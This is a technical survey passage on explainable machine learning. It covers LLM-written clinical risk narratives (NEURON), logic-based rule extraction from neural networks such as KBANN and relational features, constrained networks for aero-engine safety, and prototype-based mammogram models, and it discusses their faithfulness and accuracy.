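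So adding knowledge to the inputs does not by itself explain anything. The same ontology went into NEURON twice, as vectors and as counts, and only the counts kept the names. It is unclear whether the system needs the vectors, because the team never tested the 18 items with the counts alone. If that version had also reached an AUC of about 0.76, the designers could have dropped the unreadable vectors with almost no loss of performance. De Fauw and colleagues ran the equivalent comparison for the tissue map.

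### From scores to a narrative

NEURON has a second step, in which a language model writes an explanation in ordinary prose. Chandrasekaran and colleagues added it because they consider SHAP charts hard for clinicians to interpret. The language model receives five kinds of material:

- the factors with the largest SHAP scores, and whether each raised or lowered the risk
- the 18 items, marked against published thresholds (for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of poor kidney function, the threshold is 43 mg/dL)
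- the patient's SNOMED terms
- short statements of clinical knowledge about each of the 18 items
- notes that staff wrote during the stay

A search step retrieves the relevant terms and notes for each patient (retrieval-augmented generation). Ordinary code writes the sections on the SHAP factors and the 18 items, so the language model has fewer chances to get them wrong. The language model then combines everything into a closing paragraph on the patient's overall risk.

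In the published example, that paragraph reads much like a colleague's summary of the case. It links high urea and low urine output to a combined failure of heart and kidneys, attributes low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs, and notes that acute respiratory failure complicates the patient's condition. It recommends closer monitoring of the kidneys and more help with breathing.

Most of the narrative describes the patient, though, and very little of it explains the prediction. The risk model received a urea level and an oxygen level, but it had no input for "probably due to fluid in the lungs", so that cause cannot have contributed to its answer. The risk model never receives the staff notes either, so anything in the narrative that appears only in those notes cannot have affected the prediction, even if it is true and medically important. A reader has no easy way to separate such statements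 from the ones that come from SHAP. The prompt makes this harder because it instructs the language model not to mention "SHAP, attribution, coefficients, or internal mechanics".

The team reports that the language model also kept adding outside information despite explicit rules and five sources of evidence, and that they had to clean up parts of the prompt to limit this. In some runs a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine when the data showed otherwise. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters was more reliable, and the team used it for the final narratives. A still stronger model would probably invent less, but with the same instructions it could still mix facts that influenced the prediction with facts that did not.

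### Whether the preferred text is more faithful

To compare the narratives with SHAP, the team turned the SHAP scores into text. Another language model, gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, then rated both versions on four "human-aligned" criteria, with no human raters. The narratives averaged 0.807 and the SHAP text 0.558.

| Criterion | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
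| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

Faithfulness accounts for less than a hundredth of the difference between the two averages. The rest comes from the other three criteria, which concern how the text reads and what a clinician might do with it. The largest gap is in sensemaking. Its definition puts a list of scores at a disadvantage because it includes whether the explanation builds an interpretive narrative, which a list can hardly do.

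Even the near-tie on faithfulness is hard to interpret. The judge read the texts and rated whether they reflected the factors supplied, without running the risk model to see whether those factors mattered. Everything in the narrative about the risk model's reasoning comes from SHAP, so its account of that reasoning can be no more faithful than the SHAP scores. The team also calculated that the narratives mentioned factors carrying 94% of the weight of the main SHAP scores, but this figure leaves out the vectors. They repeated the comparison 30 times on the same patient's data, which measures how much the wording varies but shows little about how the narratives would do across different patients.

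A better test would be to change the risk model's inputs. If the narrative attributes a patient's risk to low urine output, an analyst can set that value to normal and see whether the predicted risk falls. One could also give the language model another patient's SHAP scores while keeping the notes the same. If the narrative hardly changed, it would evidently depend more on the notes than on the prediction. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report neither test. They recommend using the narratives alongside SHAP, not in its place, and plan a study with clinicians.

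Clinicians may rate SHAP more highly than the language model did. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with professionals who treat heart disease, participants strongly supported SHAP charts. Several first needed a brief explanation of SHAP values, but most then found the chart intuitive. They saw a coloured chart and the language model rated a text version, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Many participants liked the charts because they matched clinical experience, and one said that the top factor was the one they would have guessed. As with the dog-and-wolf classifier, such a match is weak evidence of faithfulness.

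### Inputs that a chemist can read

A network can work without vectors like those in NEURON. In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019) used networks in which every input is a true-or-false statement about a molecule, like the benzene-ring example from Dash and colleagues. One such statement is that the molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring (a ring closed by an ester group). When the input is 1, a chemist knows exactly what it means and can check it on a drawing of the molecule.

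The method samples its inputs from the vast number of possible statements. It picks a training molecule at random, collects the facts that hold for it in the chemical vocabulary, and draws a random combination of those facts. It keeps the combination as an input unless it already has an equivalent one. After up to 10,000 draws, the networks had between about 200 and 7,100 inputs, depending on the task. The rest of each network was an ordinary neural network with three or four hidden layers.

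Readable inputs did not seem to make the predictions less accurate. On six of seven datasets, covering toxic effects and drugs for Alzheimer's disease, the networks were more accurate than the best earlier logic-based learning results that Srinivasan and colleagues list. Srinivasan and colleagues did not compare their networks with ones that lacked the logical statements. Dash and colleagues reproduce results from 70 other datasets in which adding similar statements improved an ordinary network's accuracy.

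### A logical stand-in for one prediction

The layers between the statements and the answer remain opaque, so explaining a prediction still takes a post hoc method. Srinivasan and colleagues adapted LIME's idea of imitating the network only near one case. Suppose the network predicts that a molecule causes cancer. The method first finds the training molecules that differ from this one in at most five statements. It runs these neighbours through the network and records the predictions, ignoring the correct answers. Then it searches among the statements that are true of the molecule for a short rule, of the form "if these statements hold, the molecule causes cancer", that reproduces the network's predictions as closely as possible. The measure of success is

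$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A^{+} + A^{-}}{N^{+} + N^{-}}$$

where $N^{+}$ is the number of neighbours that the network puts in the same class as the molecule and $N^{-}$ is the number it puts in another class. $A^{+}$ counts the neighbours in the first group that the rule covers, and $A^{-}$ counts those in the second group that it leaves out. If the network predicts cancer for six of eight neighbours, and the rule covers five of those six and neither of the other two, the fidelity is (5 + 2) / 8, or about 0.88.

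Average fidelity on the seven datasets ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, and the rules averaged only one to three statements. However, the groups of neighbours were small, averaging between 3 and 19 molecules. The average for the cancer data was three, and with hundreds of true statements to choose from, it is not hard to find a rule that fits three molecules. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that the neighbourhoods contain a mix of classes, so a rule cannot score well by default, and that five differences in chemical structure can be substantial. When they allowed ten differences, the groups grew to between 20 and 83 molecules and fidelity dropped only slightly, to between 0.83 and 0.97, which is better evidence that the rules capture something about the network.

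For one prediction from the cancer data, the network had 2,196 inputs, of which 397 were true of the molecule. The rule a chemist would see used five of these and matched the network on the molecule and all its neighbours. One of the five statements is that the substance tested negative in salmonella bacteria and positive in mouse lymphoma cells. Another is only that the molecule has a hydrogen atom of a certain type with a charge of at least 0.115. An expert who saw the rule correctly identified the molecule's class.

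The same rule is readable but puzzling, because it requires a positive Ames test as well as the negative result in salmonella, and the standard Ames test uses salmonella. The two entries may come from different experiments, or one may be an error. A chemist can spot the oddity and look up the data, which would be impossible if the test results had been merged into a vector. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that people who can read a rule may still not understand it, and they did not test understanding beyond this kind of example.

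High fidelity means that the rules agree with the network, which may itself be wrong. On the cancer data, the rules agreed with the network 99% of the time, but the network was right only 68% of the time. An explanation should reproduce a model's mistakes, so this is not a fault in the method, but a chemist should not read the rules as findings about what causes cancer.

A more serious problem is that when several rules fit equally well, the method chooses the one whose terms an expert has ranked as more relevant. For the cancer data, genetic test results rank highest and individual atoms and bonds lowest. This ranking affected the choice in 77% of the explanations for that dataset. It probably makes the rules more sensible to a chemist, but the choice does not depend on the network, which may have relied on the atoms and bonds. NEURON's narratives similarly favour what sounds medically reasonable.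 The logical rules carry less risk, because every candidate must first match the network's predictions, and anyone with access to the network can repeat that check.

Separate true-or-false inputs also lose some information about how facts fit together. In a standard puzzle in logic-based learning, the task is to distinguish eastbound from westbound trains. Two trains may each have a short carriage and a closed carriage, while only one has a carriage that is both. A network cannot tell these trains apart if its only inputs are whether a train has a short carriage and whether it has a closed one. Dash and colleagues note that the combination has to be a separate input.

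In *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (2022), Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues addressed this by giving every node in the network a logical definition, not only the inputs. Their method composes each later node's definition from those of the nodes that feed into it, so a later node can stand for "has a carriage that is both short and closed" even if no input does. They used these networks to explain the predictions of a separate, opaque model on ten real datasets.

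## In the network: building a neural network from written rules

Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues gave every node of a network a logical definition. About thirty years earlier, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin had done something similar, but they started from rules that experts had already written. Their system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks), turns the rules into a neural network that gives the same answers, then trains that network on examples. Another program turns the trained network back into rules. KBANN is the classic example of the method Beaudouin and colleagues described, in which units and connections mirror expert rules.

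The method suits fields where experts know roughly how something works but their rules are incomplete or partly wrong. Training corrects the rules, and if the corrected rules are still readable, an expert can learn from them.

### From rules to units and weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) matches each part of a rule set to a part of a network. Known facts become input units and final conclusions become output units. Intermediate conclusions, which some rules produce and others use, become hidden units. Wherever a conclusion depends on a condition, a weighted link connects them.

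Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold called the bias, and converts the result into an activation between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

$$\text{activation} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{sum} - \text{bias})}}$$

The program gives every link from a required condition a weight of $\omega$ and every link from a forbidden condition $-\omega$. It sets the bias to $(P - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\omega$, where $P$ is the number of required conditions. Towell and Shavlik found that $\omega = 4$ worked well. For the rule "A if B, C and D", $P$ is 3 and the bias is 2.5 × 4 = 10.

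| Conditions that are true | Weighted sum | Sum minus bias | Activation of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Any two | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Any one | 4 | −6 | 0.002 |

The unit therefore behaves almost like the rule. The bias is always half a weight below the full sum, so a rule with six conditions also gives 0.88 when all of them hold and 0.12 when one is missing. If the rule also included "and not E", a true E would subtract 4 from the sum and lower the activation to 0.12.

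When several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own unit. These units feed into another unit, which has a bias of only 2, so any one of them can switch it on. If the conditions of two rules fed a single unit directly, some conditions from each could switch it on even when neither rule held.

The program then connects every unit to all the units one level above it, giving the new links weights very close to zero. These links hardly affect the answers at first, but they let training add conditions that the experts left out. Experts can also mark a rule as a definition, which training cannot change.

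### What training added to the rules

Towell and Shavlik's main test was recognising promoters in bacterial DNA. A promoter is a short stretch just before a gene, where the protein RNA polymerase attaches to begin copying the gene. Their colleague Michiel Noordewier drew 14 rules from the biological literature. Under these rules, a promoter needs two contact sites, about 10 and 35 letters before the start of the gene, and a suitable twist in the DNA (its "conformation").

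The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. Since DNA has four letters, the network needed four inputs per position, or 228 in all. The written rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, so they were right about exactly half. The untrained network was therefore wrong about every promoter, with high confidence. Training with the usual error measure hardly corrects very confident units, so Towell and Shavlik used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

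Training made KBANN much more accurate. With 80 examples, it misclassified 7.5% of new sequences, while FOCL, a program that edits logical rules directly, misclassified 14.2%. KBANN was also at least five percentage points more accurate than two other rule-editing programs, EITHER and Labyrinth-k, at every training set size. Its lead over an ordinary neural network was about 20 points with very few examples and about four with the most. It needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, whereas the ordinary network needed more than 50.

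The rules helped less in a second task, finding the splice junctions where a cell cuts superfluous pieces out of a gene's message. The written rules classified 61% of the 3,190 examples correctly. KBANN again had a large lead when examples were scarce, but with the largest training set the ordinary network was about two points better. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules for this task were too sparse, or that they kept the network from finding a better solution different from the experts'.

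They also tested where the benefit came from. A network with KBANN's layout but random starting weights did no better than an ordinary network. Connecting an ordinary network mainly to the letters that the rules mention helped somewhat, but did not produce the full benefit. The advantage depended on KBANN's layout and starting weights together.

KBANN tolerated some mistakes in the rules much better than others. It still beat the ordinary network when the team added one irrelevant condition for every two real ones. But when they reversed 30% of the conditions, so that a required letter became forbidden or vice versa, KBANN did worse than a network with no rules.

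### Getting rules back out

A network built from readable rules can become unreadable after training. The 1994 paper lists this as its first limitation: "The concepts KBANN learns are incomprehensible to humans." Training adjusted about 3,000 links in the promoter network, leaving each with its own weight.

One way to recover rules is to find every set of inputs that is sufficient to switch on each unit. A unit with 228 inputs has more than 10<sup>68</sup> possible sets, so any practical program has to limit the search. Towell and Shavlik's version still produced 322 rules for promoters. They noticed that such rule sets often used several rules to express one pattern. In a shorter set for promoters, for example, three rules together meant that any two of three conditions were enough. They therefore designed a method to find rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions".

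Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a unit Z that has seven inputs, A to G, and a bias of 10.9. It takes six steps:

1. Group the links with similar weights. Here A, C and F have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 6.1 and 1.1.
3. Remove any group that cannot affect the unit. One heavy link and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is below the bias, while two heavy links alone add up to 12.2. The light links therefore never make a difference.
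4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when a unit switches on.
5. Write the unit as a rule: Z is true if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9.
6. Simplify the rule where possible: Z is true if at least two of A, C and F are true.

In practice, the program usually carries out the third step by checking the training examples one by one and removing a group of links if no example needs it.

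In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) compared the extracted rules with the networks and with other programs. For promoters, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than the rules from three symbolic methods. For splice junctions, where 1,000 examples were available, inserting rules, training the network and extracting new rules gave no better accuracy than C4.5, a much simpler, standard decision-tree program that used no expert knowledge.

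The promoter rules were also compact, with nine rules compared with the 14 that Noordewier had written. The rules about the twist of the DNA had disappeared. EITHER also dropped them, so their removal probably reflects the data rather than a quirk of KBANN. A biologist could take it as evidence that the twist matters less than the literature had suggested.

### One rule before and after training

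The contact site 35 letters before the gene shows what training did. Positions count backwards from the start of the gene.

| | Condition for the site |
|---|---|
| A rule before training | Positions −37 to −32 read CTTGAC |
| A similar rule after training | At least three of these hold: C at −37, T at −35, G at −34, A at −33, C at −32 |

The new rule is far more lenient. If all four letters were equally common, random DNA would satisfy the old rule once in 4,096 tries and the new one about once in ten. The leniency makes sense biologically, because real promoters vary and no single letter appears in all of them. A sequence still needs the other contact site to count as a promoter.

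Some of the extracted rules are more complex. Another rule for the same site gives 4 points for each letter that matches TTGAT at positions −36 to −32 and 1.5 for each that matches TCC at −34 to −32. It subtracts 1.5 for each letter that matches a third pattern at −36 to −32, which is an A or G followed by GAGG. The site counts as present if the total exceeds 10, so TTGCC passes with 15 and TTGGG fails with 9. A reader can check these sums by hand but would struggle to put into words what the rule describes. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

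### When the rules and the network disagree

The extracted rules reproduce the network's correct answers much better than its mistakes. On the splice-junction training examples, they agreed with the network 95% of the time when it was right but only 31% of the time when it was wrong. For promoters the figures were 98% and 10%, although the 10% is based on few cases because the networks made few errors on their training data. Someone who wants to know why the network got a case wrong will usually find that the rules give a different answer.

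The cause seems to be the same pruning that makes the rules readable. It removes many weak links, which often reflect accidents of the training data and can together cause the network to make errors. Towell and Shavlik saw the pruning as an advantage because it sometimes made the rules more accurate than the network. For explanation, the simplest solution is to discard the network and use the extracted rules to make decisions. A person can then follow every decision exactly, and in these two tasks the change would not have measurably reduced accuracy.

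Towell and Shavlik also tested whether extraction finds the right rules by using artificial problems with known answers. The task was to classify 432 imaginary figures by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. They gave KBANN slightly wrong rules and checked whether training and extraction would repair them. In a problem with four simple rules, the method recovered the correct rules from four of five faulty versions and added a few useless conditions in the fifth. In a harder problem, where exactly two of six conditions had to hold, the network could not even learn its training examples for seven of the 15 faulty versions. An ordinary network could reliably learn this problem from 47% of the figures, so starting with a nearly correct rule can make learning harder than starting with no rule.

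### Whether a unit keeps its meaning

Each extracted rule takes its name from the original rules, but training can change what the unit with that name detects. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final answer, so a unit labelled "minus-35" will start responding to something else if that makes it more useful. A reader who sees the label will still assume that the unit detects a minus-35 site.

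Suppose a bank builds a network from its lending rules, and one hidden unit stands for "unstable income". The rules have no term for heavy debt, although debt predicts default. Training may then make the unit respond to both unstable income and heavy debt. The bank would tell an applicant with a steady job and large debts that it refused the loan because of unstable income. This explanation would be readable but wrong, and no one could detect the error from the explanation alone.

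Towell and Shavlik recognised the problem and expected it to be worst in cases like this one, where the rules lack a term that the task requires. They gave little evidence that it was uncommon. They reported that meanings in the trained networks they examined "usually are quite stable", but gave no figures and cited earlier work by Richard Sutton that suggested otherwise. The promoter rules offer some indirect support for their claim. Training could have connected the units for the two contact sites to any of the 57 positions, yet the extracted rules for each site mention only letters in or right beside it. A direct test would check whether each unit switches on for sequences in which laboratory work has located its site and stays off for others.

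They also proposed having a program flag units whose meaning has shifted, so that an expert can review them, and penalising changes to the weights from their starting values during training. The penalty would probably keep the labels accurate for longer but leave less room to correct the rules. The 1994 experiments did not use this penalty.

### Constrained networks for aircraft engines

Safety engineers had a different reason to want a network made of rules. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly, of the University of York, observed that neural networks in safety-critical systems had only advisory roles because nobody could make a convincing argument that they were safe. Tests measure how often a network errs on a sample of cases, but an engineer also has to identify the dangerous failures and show that the design prevents them. Kurd and Kelly set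 out four criteria for a safe network:

- it computes the intended function, or a safe part of it
- its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable as it learns, so that correct outputs do not later become wrong
- it tolerates faulty inputs
- it never produces a hazardous output

They argued that testing from outside could not establish the first of these, and that engineers needed a network whose parts had a meaning they could analyse. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes such a network, the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN). It consists of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. In the rule "if the shaft speed is high, reduce the fuel", for example, a speed might count as high to degree 0.7. The engineers first analyse which outputs would be hazardous, then derive limits that the rules must stay within however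 much they adapt.

These limits provide a kind of explanation that KBANN does not. An engineer can say which outputs the network can never produce and why, even if they cannot say why it produced a particular fuel flow. This explanation is global and remains true as the network learns, provided the limits are correct.

*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applied the design to a simulated jet engine, where the network could adapt as the engine wore out. A demonstration in simulation is still some way from certifying a network for a real aircraft.

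In a later paper, *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that safety engineers cannot practically work out such limits for controllers with several inputs, which engines need. Fixed limits can also become wrong in an emergency. In normal flight, the engine in their example should keep a 6.6% margin from surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow that can destroy the engine. If the pilot needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision, a 1% margin is acceptable, and a controller that holds to 6.6% could cause the crash. Kurd and colleagues proposed recalculating the limits during flight, but this would require a very accurate model of the engine and a further argument that the recalculation is safe.

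Hessami and Sutherland (2019) wrote in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems* that experts still considered it impossible to prove such systems acceptably safe, partly because nobody could show how a network reaches its conclusions.

### How well people can use short rules

Towell and Shavlik judged readability by counting rules and conditions and by reading the rules. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) measured readability on people in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They taught about a hundred participants to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti by invented rules. One rule was that a cactus grows slowly if it is short and has arms, spines, flowers, a thick stem and no leaf-like shape. For each kind of plant or fungus, participants saw two examples with an explanation, then classified six new cases without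 explanations.

The explanations came in four versions. The first listed every condition the program had used. The second grouped details that led to the same result, such as "water or mud" for two habitats that both show a flower needs water. The third left out details that made no difference among the cases in the study, and the fourth both grouped and left out details.

Participants who saw grouped details made significantly fewer mistakes than those who saw the full list, whether or not the explanation also left details out. Leaving details out did not significantly improve accuracy by itself. Participants who saw both changes answered faster than those who saw the full list or grouping alone, so the omissions probably account for the speed. These results are tentative because the overall effect on accuracy only just reached statistical significance, and only 15 people saw the version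 that left details out without grouping them.

Even with such short rules, people correctly classified only 82% of the cases that belonged to the category and 70% of those that did not, where guessing would have given 50%. Some of the errors must be due to memory, since the explanations were no longer on the screen. Still, the point-scoring rules from the promoter network are much harder, and there is little reason to expect people to apply them reliably without a calculator.

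The participants did not notice the benefit. Their confidence and their ratings of how useful the explanations were did not differ significantly between versions. A designer who chose a version by asking users which they preferred would have missed the improvement.

KBANN's extraction simplifies rules in both of these ways. Its rules use single letters for groups of DNA letters, such as R for "A or G", and it removes links that no training example needs. But in both systems, a detail is irrelevant only for certain cases. One of the flower rules requires spiky leaves, but Saribatur and colleagues could leave out this condition because every flower in their example had them. A reader who applied the shortened rule to a smooth-leaved flower could get the wrong answer. Leaving out detail helps people as long as new cases resemble the old ones, and an explanation should come with a description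 of the cases it covers.

### Why extraction has not scaled up

KBANN accepts only propositional rules, which refer to fixed facts such as "position −35 is a T" and cannot contain variables. A general statement such as "if one person is another's parent, the second is the first's child" needs variables to stand for the two people. The rules also cannot form a circle in which a conclusion depends on itself, and KBANN cannot record an expert's uncertainty about a rule. Many later hybrids avoid the restriction on variables by keeping the rules in a separate logical component.

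A more basic limit is that the extraction method works only on networks built from rules. Modern networks start from random weights, so their hidden units have no labels to put in a rule, and the units may not be clearly on or off. Methods that do not need labels produce too many rules. In 1988 Saito and Nakano extracted rules from an ordinary network for medical diagnosis, allowing at most four conditions per rule. Towell and Shavlik report that this still produced more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs. A complete translation of a large language model into rules of this kind would be far too long for anyone to read.

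Researchers working on larger networks therefore usually aim for less than a full translation. Saribatur and colleagues mention two approaches. One fits a readable decision tree to the trained network, though the tree may differ from the network in exactly the cases that matter. The other, causal abstraction, starts with a simple model proposed by a person and tests whether parts of the network play the same roles as the model's variables. Researchers change the activity in one part of the network and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. KBANN's labels could have been tested in the same way, by switching off the "minus-35" unit while the network processed a sequence that has the site and checking whether it stopped recognising the promoter.

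## In the network: teaching a mammogram model where to look

In KBANN, training could change what a labelled unit detected without changing its label. A prototype network instead has units that each store the network's internal description of a small patch from a training image and respond to similar patches in a new image. This design comes from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). Beaudouin and colleagues cited it next to a diagram that shows medical knowledge being used to teach a network which part of an image matters. *IAIA-BL* (2021), by Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues at Duke University, combined prototypes with this kind of teaching in a model for mammograms.

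The model classifies the margin, or edge, of a breast mass that a radiologist has already found. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has thin spikes that often indicate cancer. The model then uses the margin to estimate the probability that the mass is malignant. Radiologists recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of malignancy, so a bare prediction of 5% leads to the same action as one of 95%. Barnett and colleagues concluded that a model could help with the decision only if it also explained its predictions.

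### How patches become a score

An ordinary image network, VGG-16, first turns the picture of the mass into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each described by 512 numbers. A prototype is also a list of 512 numbers. The model subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up to get a distance $d$, which it converts into a similarity:

$$s = \log\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when a cell matches the prototype exactly. The similarity is high for a close match and approaches zero as the distance grows. Each prototype produces 196 similarities, one per cell, which the model can display as a heat map over the mammogram. The model then averages the nine highest. Chen and colleagues had used only the highest, but the margin of a mass runs through many cells.

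The final model has eleven prototypes. The following example uses three, with invented distances and $\epsilon$ = 0.0001, and assumes that each prototype's nine best cells are equally distant from it.

| Prototype | Distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Spiculated | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Indistinct | 0.30 | 1.47 |
| Circumscribed | 1.00 | 0.69 |

At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own margin type and −1 for the other two. The score for "spiculated" is therefore 3.93 − 1.47 − 0.69 = 1.77. The same calculation gives −3.15 for "indistinct" and −4.71 for "circumscribed". A standard formula (softmax) turns these scores into probabilities, and "spiculated" gets 99%. Training later adjusts the weights, but each score is still a weighted sum.

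A second formula combines the three margin scores into a probability of cancer:

$$M = 6\,y_{\text{spiculated}} - 10\,y_{\text{indistinct}} - 16\,y_{\text{circumscribed}}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(M - 155)/100}}$$

In the example, $M$ is about 117 and the probability is 41%. About 75 of the 117 points come from the low circumscribed score, so the mass counts as risky mostly because it doesn't look smooth. The real model has more prototypes, so its scores have a different range.

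A radiologist can also question the formula itself. It lowers the predicted risk when a margin is indistinct. Barnett and colleagues describe this as expected, but radiologists generally regard indistinct margins as suspicious. When one of the three scores rises, the others tend to fall, so a single coefficient may be misleading on its own.

### How the radiologist's marks enter training

The team first trained a plain prototype network on mammograms. It was accurate on the validation images, but some of its "spiculated" prototypes showed healthy tissue. The network had learned to use something around the masses that correlated with spiculation in this dataset. The team could see the problem because prototypes can be displayed.

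To correct it, a radiologist marked the parts of the margin that reveal its type on 30 training images. Training then minimised a loss with four terms. A shorter paper by the same team, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), gives the weights:

$$L = \text{CrossEntropy} + 0.8\,C + 0.08\,S + 0.001\,F$$

The cross-entropy term penalises wrong margin types, as in KBANN. The next two terms arrange the patches around the prototypes. If $D_{ij}$ is the average distance between prototype $j$ and the nine closest cells of image $i$, then over $n$ training images

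$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{j\,\in\,\text{same type}} D_{ij}, \qquad S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{j\,\in\,\text{other types}} D_{ij}$$

The cluster cost $C$ is low when every image has cells close to some prototype of its own margin type, and the separation cost $S$ is low when every image's cells are far from the prototypes of the other types.

The last term, $F$, uses the radiologist's marks:

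$$F = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{marked}} \Big( \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{same type}} \lVert m_i \odot A_{ij} \rVert + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{other types}} \lVert A_{ij} \rVert \Big)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the heat map of prototype $j$ on image $i$. The mask $m_i$ is 0 at every pixel the radiologist marked as relevant and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. The double bars denote the overall strength of what remains. The penalty therefore applies to a prototype of the right type only when it responds outside the marked area, and to a prototype of the wrong type wherever it responds. Each training step used 10 finely marked images and 75 others, for which the relevant area was the whole mass, which radiologists had enclosed in a rectangle.

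The team then replaced each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same margin type. After this step, called projection, the patch a doctor sees is the one the model compares with the new image. Next they adjusted the weights of the margin scores, and repeated these stages until the loss stopped falling. They fitted the cancer formula last and separately, so that the cancer labels could not change what the prototypes detected.

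### Accuracy and attention

The data consisted of 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke. The team left out 620 masses, most of which had margins obscured by other tissue, and tested the model on 78 of the remaining 516. They compared it with a plain prototype network and with VGG-16 trained in the usual way. To see which image regions influenced VGG-16's predictions, they used two versions of Grad-CAM, a post hoc heatmap method.

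| | IAIA-BL | Plain prototype network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type (average AUC) | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Malignancy (AUC) | 0.84 | not reported | 0.87 |
| Attention on the mass | 94% | 51% | 45% or 53% |
| Attention on the marked part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21% or 24% |

The attention figures show what share of the strongest 5% of heat-map pixels falls in the relevant region. With detailed marks on only 30 images, the model's attention moved almost entirely onto the mass. The Moorfields system needed far more marking, but it also had many more kinds of tissue to label.

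The result for the margin is weaker, since most of the strongest response still lies outside the part the radiologist marked. Each grid cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the heat map can't follow a thin edge exactly, which may account for some of this. The loss also directly penalises what these figures measure, so we would expect an improvement. Accuracy fell when the team doubled the weight of the penalty $F$ in preliminary tests.

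In one case, the model misclassified a spiculated mass as circumscribed, and its heat maps highlighted only the smooth upper part of the edge. A radiologist who saw spikes along the bottom would know from the heat maps what the model had missed and could overrule it.

### The dispute over accuracy

Cynthia Rudin, senior author on both network papers, had already argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about health or liberty should come from models that people can read directly. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

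Even an explanation that always predicts the same outcome as the model can give the wrong reason. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation based on race could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well, even though the model never used race. Rudin also criticises heatmaps, giving an example where the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same for one photograph of a dog.

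This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a model. SHAP scores like those in the bank example can be correct but incomplete, and that may be good enough for some purposes.

People usually object that readable models are less accurate. A chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data. In theory, we should expect some loss of accuracy, because a constraint rules out some functions a network could otherwise learn. On new cases, however, a constraint can improve accuracy if it rules out mistakes such as relying on healthy tissue.

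Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the largest gains came from correcting the data after people interpreted the results.

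Images are a harder test. Chen and colleagues trained prototype versions of six standard networks to recognise 200 bird species. Two were 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the originals, and the other four were 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate. Combining three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. But ordinary networks usually improve when combined too, and the combined model had up to 6,000 prototypes, which makes it much harder to read.

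On mammograms, the coached model matched VGG-16 in classifying margins and scored slightly lower in predicting malignancy. The malignancy test used only 75 images, and the plausible range for the coached model's AUC is 0.74 to 0.94, so the true difference could be zero or large. VGG-16 could also use the whole image. Barnett and colleagues suggest that it may have inferred a patient's age from the density of the breast tissue, which they consider confounding information. But age is a real risk factor, so some of the information a readable model excludes may be useful.

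These results, like the equal error rates of the two eye-scan systems, contradict the claim that readable models are always less accurate, but they don't show that readable models are always as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well, but a regulator could not tell from 75 images whether 0.84 and 0.87 count as equal. Rudin's weaker proposal, that sellers of opaque models must report how accurate readable alternatives are, would be easier to apply.

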